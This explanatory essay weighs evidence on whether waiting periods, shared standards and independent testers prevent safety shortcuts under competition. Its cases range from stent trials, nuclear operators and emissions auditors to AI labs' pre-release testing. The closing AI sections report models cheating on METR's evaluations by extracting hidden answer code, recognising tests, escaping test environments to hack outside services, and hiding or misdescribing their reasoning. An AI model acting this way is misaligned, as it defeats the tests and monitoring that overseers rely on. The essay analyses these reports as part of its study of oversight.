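Many stents were on sale in Europe while still in American trials, so Grennan and Town could see how European doctors responded to evidence from the trials. Use of these stents increased and became steadier over time, as would be expected if doctors were learning how good the stents were and preferred to avoid uncertainty. Stents that were not in American trials showed neither pattern. European doctors apparently learned almost nothing from everyday use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to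 which results.

Grennan and Town then modelled the value of longer trials. Each month of testing adds about the same amount of information but reduces the remaining uncertainty by less than the month before. The table shows their estimate, in dollars per patient, of how far a chosen stent falls short of what doctors expected.

| Extra months of trials beyond European rules | Average shortfall |
| --- | --- |
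| 0 | $560 |
| 6 | $429 |
| 12 | $348 |
| 18 | $292 |
| 24 | $252 |

The first six months reduce the shortfall by $131 and the last six by only $40. Each month also delays a useful product and costs the maker about $1.6 million, which may deter some makers from entering the market. The benefits and drawbacks balance at 16 or 17 months beyond the European requirement, with a margin of error of several months. American practice was statistically indistinguishable from this best length. Extending the European requirement to match it would have raised the total value of stents to patients and makers by about 4% to 6%.

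These gains shrink to between 1% and 3% if Europe can continue to learn from American trials, and the 1% estimate could easily be zero. The best extra wait is then 6 to 13 months. Europe was partly relying on tests that American rules had forced companies to run. This differs from a release race but has a similar cause, since each side would like the other to do the testing.

The best length also varies greatly with the product. The best wait would have ranged from almost no extra testing, if doctors had been half as uncertain about new stents, to 18 or 19 months, if they had been twice as uncertain. Because both regions already required safety checks, the study measures the value of knowing how well a stent works. It can't be used to estimate how many injuries a longer wait would prevent, and it leaves out any inventions that companies would abandon at an earlier stage.

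Grennan and Town view long testing more favourably than Peltzman did, but the two results are compatible. Peltzman estimated the effect of a whole law on every kind of drug, while Grennan and Town asked how much testing suits one kind of device and put a value on the information that trials produce.

### When waiting only adds delay

Waiting in a review queue delays a product without testing it. Generic drugs are the clearest case, because patients have already used the original for years. The Hatch-Waxman Act required the FDA to decide on each application within 180 days. By 2015, according to Mulligan, the agency had thousands of applications pending and the median approval took 42 months. The FDA still had to inspect factories, but inspections can't account for a wait that long. The backlog also protected existing sellers from competition. Generics sold for only 6% less than the branded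 drug when there was one approved generic, but for 48% less when there were two.

During an emergency, even a short delay can be very expensive. Mulligan estimates that a six-month delay to COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States about $470 billion in deaths alone. Adding lost work, schooling and other activity brings the total to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion. At that rate, Pfizer's 11-day wait would have cost between $28 billion and $120 billion. That range is probably too high, because factories kept making doses and could ship them as soon as the FDA approved the vaccine.

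The FDA kept that cost down by letting the follow-up overlap with work the companies had to do anyway. By the same calculation, a separate two-month wait after the efficacy results came in would have cost about $160 billion to $680 billion, with little extra chance of finding the rare clots.

The vaccine cases offer the best evidence that requiring every company to wait can prevent shortcuts. The four-week pause in 1954 allowed more tests after batches had failed, and in 2020 companies completed their follow-up despite pressure to release before an election. Neither case shows what the companies would have done without the rule. The drug and stent studies provide better evidence about the downsides of waiting, and they support basing the length of the wait on how much the remaining tests are likely to reveal.

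## Whether shared standards and independent testers prevent shortcuts

Competitors can agree on a common waiting period, but they can also agree on the tests themselves by promising to follow a shared standard. In the earlier example of two identical firms, a firm earns 50 if both test and 70 if it skips its tests while its rival tests, so it gains 20 by breaking the promise.

Suppose an inspector has probability q of catching a firm that skips its tests, and a firm that is caught pays a penalty of F. The promise holds only if qF is more than 20. If the inspector catches four cheats in five, a penalty of just over 25 is enough. If the inspector catches only one in five, the penalty has to exceed 100, which is twice what an honest firm earns and might bankrupt a firm that cheats. Without inspections, no penalty is large enough. The inspector must also report the truth, which is less likely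 if the firm chooses and pays the inspector.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel President Carter set up recommended an industry safety body, and the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is voluntary, but every American operator has belonged from the start, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator.

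INPO monitors data from every plant and regularly sends inspectors. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives hear them together at an annual meeting, so a poor one embarrasses a company in front of its peers. Secrecy may encourage staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades predict accidents.

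A poor assessment can also cost money. Camacho reports that insurers consult INPO's recommended practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Operators can't easily switch to a more lenient insurer, because one company covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

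Operators must also help pay for one another's accidents. Each buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public, and if the damage exceeds that, all of them contribute to a pool. The total available is more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With about 95 reactors in the country, an owner could owe over $160 million per reactor for an accident at another owner's plant. Unlike the firms in the earlier example, a nuclear operator can lose money when a competitor has an accident, so it has good reason to want its competitors inspected.

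INPO can also call on the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The paper cites Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but noted that it had few members and that regulation limited competition between them.

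The United States has had no similar accident since 1979, and its reactors, which ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980, have averaged around 90% in recent years. Camacho describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and deregulation later gave many owners a stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns. The lack of another accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Only about a tenth of American reactors' operating time to date had passed by 1979, so even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had a one-in-ten chance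 of happening that early.

Official praise for INPO is not entirely independent either. INPO and the NRC jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which describes US nuclear safety to other governments.

INPO now has to persuade newcomers to join. In 2026, nine companies were in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, which aimed to have some of the reactors running by 4 July. By April, only one of the nine had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, Camacho found. Oklo hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, and a former NRC official said that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape. The NRC was planning fewer plant inspections, partly because it considered the industry's own safety culture strong. That reasoning works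 for established operators but not for companies that have stayed outside INPO.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the public did not distinguish much between companies. In October 1989, the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

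The programme required over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the assessment. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

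King and Lenox tested the results with reports on toxic emissions that federal law required from factories. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

Responsible Care members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. The data don't establish that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but they provide no evidence that it helped.

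The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. A member could truthfully advertise a large improvement even though companies outside the programme had done at least as well.

Another possible explanation for the members' poor showing is that they reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also did not measure accidents. Responsible Care covered emergency planning and worker safety as well as emissions, so it could have made another disaster like Bhopal less likely even if it did little about routine emissions.

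King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from the respectability of membership, so a programme that admits everyone attracts poor performers. After joining, they can adopt the paperwork and skip the expensive changes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to pay for it.

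The association later introduced outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an association representative responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Members eventually also had to get outside certification of their management systems. Citing a federal government report, King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

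Praise from a former critic is some evidence, but it cannot replace figures on emissions and accidents. Certification shows that a company has the required procedures, not that it pollutes less. Companies also hire their own certifiers, so the quality of the check depends on whether a certifier can risk disappointing a client.

### When customers choose a lenient tester

Car inspections are a good test of whether independent testers prevent shortcuts, because drivers choose the garage and usually just want to pass. New York licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price. A garage can earn far more from repairing a customer's car over the years than from the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the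 next year.

A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so the increase amounts to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Over four years, that adds up to at least 39,000 extra passes.

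Crowded areas might simply have healthier cars or better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that would point to cheating.

- Stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police forces and universities, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours.
- The effect appeared in cars built up to 2000 and almost disappeared in newer ones. Looser rules for the older cars made it easier to hide a fault by wiping the car's computer memory before the test.
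- Stations less than a year old responded to competitors several times as strongly as established ones. Most new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers.
- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Each of these patterns could have another cause, but it is hard to think of one innocent explanation for all four. The researchers still caution that their results do not definitively show causation, because garages choose where to open.

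In Chile, the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used over 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study the effect of letting a new company into an area. The chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so inspectors rejected about half as many vehicles.

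The effect was strongest where a single company had previously had a monopoly. The New York estimate may be so small because most garages there already had rivals, and one more made little difference. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competitors too.

They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a new company entered. This estimate is less reliable because the government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing, which also increases pollution. The pass-rate result is more convincing because it compares the same vehicles and companies before and after the entry. The researchers found no effect on traffic accidents.

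Barahona and colleagues recommend giving one company the sole right to test cars in each area. Companies would compete for the contract, but drivers could not take a failed car to a more lenient tester. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have such a system. Another option is to keep several companies and assign each driver to one of them. Either change might make inspections slower, because they became 26% quicker after a rival entered, though less careful checks may explain some of the time saved.

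Stricter limits are a poor substitute for changing testers' incentives. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

This evidence concerns competition between testers, not between the makers of a product. But a maker in a release race has even more reason than a driver to want a quick pass. If several testers compete for its business, the race can weaken the tests even when the maker never asks anyone to lie. Concern for reputation is unlikely to prevent this, because it encourages safety only when the customer wants a sound product, and a tester's customer usually wants a favourable report.

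### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make testers more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many of its most polluting factories to submit an annual emissions audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

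| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees from the factory | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | An independent team repeated 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

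A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but the ordinary price was 24,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the independent team to some of the ordinary factories. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the team found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the team's. Random measurement errors would not produce this cluster just below the limit.

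Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The reform cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, but Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were probably genuine because the factories involved had bad records.

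Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

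### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Every factory in the reformed group received the whole package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the package worked, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat checks.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate. But all auditors in the reformed group became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

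Weak evidence suggests that the repeat checks mattered too. Late in the experiment, auditing firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at ordinary factories, where they had not previously expected checks. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool.

Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money. If auditors are checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. If they are randomly assigned but paid too little, they still can't afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is not an experimental result. An industry that paid testers from a common fund but let each company choose its own tester could not cite Gujarat as proof that its system would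 work.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. However, research funds paid for the pool, and a permanent scheme would have to raise the money from factories or taxpayers. Two years may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who checked them.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second team can sample the same outlet ten days later and compare the numbers. Aircraft safety is harder to judge. Two competent engineers could honestly disagree about whether a design is safe, and an assigned tester might need months to understand it. For such complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors could stay with a company for more than a year before rotating. They would still be far more independent than the Boeing employees who certified parts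 of its aircraft.

### The carmakers' case and the antitrust limit

Cooperation between competitors can also slow safety improvements. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US government encouraged carmakers to work together on reducing exhaust fumes, which caused much of the country's smog. In 1955, the companies agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. The Justice Department sued them in January 1969, alleging that they had used their cooperation to hinder and delay the technology from as early as 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

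In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls. The companies allegedly wanted to avoid having to fit these controls, which added to the cost of a car but mostly benefited people other than the buyer. If one company had produced a good device, regulators might have required all of them to fit it, but if none did, they could say that the technology was not ready.

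Sharing patents can speed up the spread of an invention, but it also reduces the reward for inventing. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a smog-reducing device that would earn it $15 million if its rivals had to buy licences, but only $5 million if they could use it free. It would develop the device only if rivals had to pay. If patents were shared, all the companies would save money by waiting, and the smog in Los Angeles would continue.

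The two sides settled in 1969 after eight months of negotiation. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement banned them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The Justice Department and the companies later agreed to let the settlement lapse, but in 1981 a judge cancelled the approval of that agreement because they had not followed the required procedure.

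Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the agreement had delayed anything. The private lawsuits that followed did not settle the question either. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The original case is good evidence of what antitrust law may forbid, but much weaker evidence that cooperation made the air dirtier.

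A later European case is clearer, because the companies admitted taking part. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had discussed how large to make the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. A larger tank holds more fluid to clean exhaust but takes up boot space, so the only carmaker to fit one might lose customers. In 2021, the European Commission found that the three had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because Daimler had revealed the cartel.

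Nuclear operators also share technical information, so sharing is not harmful in itself. INPO sets minimum standards, which stop operators from gaining an advantage by doing less. Each operator is free to exceed them, and one that does can earn more from a reactor that runs reliably. The German carmakers instead agreed on a maximum, so none of them could gain an advantage by doing better. Competitors who want to slow a dangerous race should therefore be careful not to end useful competition, such as in developing better safety equipment.

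Antitrust law also makes it hard for an industry to punish members that fall short of its standards. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties competitors can impose on one another, which partly explains why Responsible Care had so few. If a trade association expels a company for skipping tests, the company can claim its rivals are trying to shut it out of the market. A later section covers the antitrust suit that chatbot users brought in 2026 against several AI labs over their support for slowing development.

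A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the minimum standard and imposing the penalties itself. It may still need the industry's help, since companies often know more about the technology. INPO's experts can look for problems that the NRC would miss, and the NRC can shut down a reactor if its operator ignores them. This arrangement depends on the regulator staying strong enough to act and on the industry reporting its own members' problems.

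## How AI labs have tested under competition

AI labs largely decide for themselves how long to test a new model. Their own staff run most of the tests, and a few outside groups may also test the model before release. The lab reports the results in a system card but often leaves out how long the testing took. Most published testing dates come from the outside groups, which see only part of a lab's work.

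OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. By April 2025, the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures for GPT-4 and later models. An AI model did much of the research and a person spot-checked it, so the list may contain mistakes. The table below combines the list with news reports and the findings of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The other testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart (US CAISI), and two specialist groups, Apollo Research and SecureBio.

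| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time allowed | What limited the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Up to 7 months | Length of each expert's access not published |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Testing ended 3 days before launch |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Could not rule out all large-scale risks |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks | Tried only simple software for running the models as agents |
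| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First results came 6 days before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Under a week | Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | A possible bug forced METR to repeat tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI, US CAISI | 8 days, one week | US CAISI's week included at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model |
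| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI, US CAISI, Apollo | 3 working days, one week, under 12 days | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Tested two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | No reliable measurement, because the model cheated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | Anthropic declined the test |

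Testing windows did not shrink steadily as competition grew. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 but three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days, and then to nothing for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that withholding the model caused concern inside the British government. A lab may also restrict access for security reasons, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was in a hurry.

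The later models were also often smaller improvements. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be at most modestly better than its predecessors, so much of what testers had learned about GPT-5 still applied. A lab that releases a slightly better model every few months can reasonably spend less time testing each one than OpenAI spent testing GPT-4.

Even so, nearly all of these windows look short by the EU's standard. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for assessing most of the serious risks. GPT-5's window came closest. METR received an early version 20 business days before launch, but its active work took only three weeks.

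Testers have complained about the lack of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) lists short deadlines, along with limited access and information, among the reasons outside tests can miss dangerous abilities. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR wrote in its o3 report that it had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. After a week with GPT-4.5, METR (2025) thought large risks were unlikely, but mainly because of what it already knew about such models. Its own tests were not enough to rule those risks out.

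These outside testers are not fully independent either. METR takes no payment for the work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but the labs decide whether it gets access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, factories could neither choose nor refuse their auditor.

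### Why calendar time can mislead

OpenAI's point about automation is fair. A shorter testing period can include just as many tests if the lab runs them in parallel. If a model needs 10 hours for each of 400 test tasks, running them one after another would take 167 days, but running 100 at a time would take less than two days.

Automation helps less when someone has to check what the results mean. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its tasks 385 times and used another AI model to look for cheating. That model flagged 27 attempts, and METR's staff read them and confirmed 14 as cheating. These were only about 4% of the attempts, but counting them as failures cut METR's main measure, the "time horizon", from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A tester with no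 time to read the flagged attempts would have overestimated the time horizon by more than a third.

METR's log also shows that a tester may be able to use only a small part of a two-week window. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI confirmed that the second version was final. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Nearly all the results METR published came from after the warning, so it had about two days to collect the ones in its draft.

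Some testing happens before the final version of a model is ready. Outside experts tested several versions of GPT-4o between early March 2024 and its launch on 13 May, while OpenAI was still training it. Counting only the days after the final version was ready would leave out most of that work. Early testing gives a lab more time to fix the problems it finds, but further training can introduce new ones, so the final version still needs to be tested.

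How much an extra week helps depends on whether testers can make good use of it. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because designing the experiments it needed would have taken too long, so more time might have helped in that case.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Another month of the same tests would have helped little, because it would mostly have produced more cheating.

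Models can also recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, acknowledges that this limits what its alignment tests can establish. It also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Testers may need better methods more than longer testing periods, although developing those methods also takes time.

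### What the safety frameworks allow when a rival moves first

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which tests and safeguards it requires before training, using or releasing a model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic take competitors' behaviour into account in their frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system would raise the danger anyway, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

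This argument is strongest for misuse, because withholding instructions for a cyberattack does little good if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model's own actions. If one lab's agents have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, a second lab with equally risky agents raises the chance of at least one such accident to almost 2%.

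In its original framework of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this general commitment in the February 2026 revision, but would still delay development in some circumstances, chiefly when it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In the revision, Anthropic also separated what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

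Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The concern is real, since a rule that bound only one of the two identical firms in the earlier example left that firm worse off. But each lab decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and in a close race it can nearly always conclude that it doesn't.

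Both clauses are direct evidence that competition influences how much safety a lab is willing to promise, because the companies give competition as their reason. Neither clause shows that either lab has cut a test.

### Delays and pauses in 2026

Labs have also held models back to their own disadvantage. Anthropic lost roughly six months by holding back Claude early on, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. In April 2026, the company decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to R&D World. Anthropic's caution did not stop the race, as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later.

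In July, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. During this time it isolated its research systems from the internet more thoroughly and extended its monitoring, which used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using.

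The large training run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the company's critical threshold but was safe enough to release with stronger safeguards. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.

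Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's safety tests. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did. How much of the improvement came from the delay is unclear, because OpenAI had also trained Astra differently from the start. Astra might also have avoided cheating only because it recognised that it was being tested.

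Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

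Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier stopping model, with the same hypothetical rival (h = 0.20 a month), a six-week delay carries about a 26% chance that the rival releases first. A company that cared only about releasing first would not accept that risk.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait works like the mandated review periods described earlier, except that it binds only one competitor.

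The labs may have had other reasons to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions theories that they were short of computing power, were trying to control spending before going public, or wanted to shut out smaller competitors. A shortage of computing power is plausible at OpenAI, which stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because of demand for Astra. But a shortage doesn't explain why the company would use more computing power for monitoring. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later training in those weeks anyway. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic does not publish its training schedule.

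Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune in early September. He called the changes of pace "a good first step" but wanted them to be predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc. He also said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Most of these decisions delayed training rather than release, so they don't show that the labs tested finished models for longer. They are some evidence that a lab in a close race can sometimes stop. OpenAI acted after an embarrassing break-in, as we would expect if concern for their reputation makes labs more careful. Anthropic says it acted without having had a break-in.

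Both companies would rather slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff signed a petition for pacing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao, argued that the labs had to coordinate to survive. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was open to a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, but also argued that competition drives progress and gives people choice.

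### Criticism from staff

Several safety staff have left these companies and blamed the speed of development. Jan Leike, who helped run OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had much more to do and would do it.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he says that AI can't be scaled up safely and that people who help scale it up "are doing something wrong". The article also describes the financial pressure on the labs. They will have to earn a profit on enormous investments, and investors expect each model to be better than the last.

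The departures continued in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

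Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because the person in charge of the safety reports would have seen how the company tested its models. But complaints about culture don't show which tests a company shortened or by how much. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of the staff, although those who stay often own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to be discreet.

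In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that many current employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, and that researchers had found no technical way to control them. Some feared that executives would put profit first.

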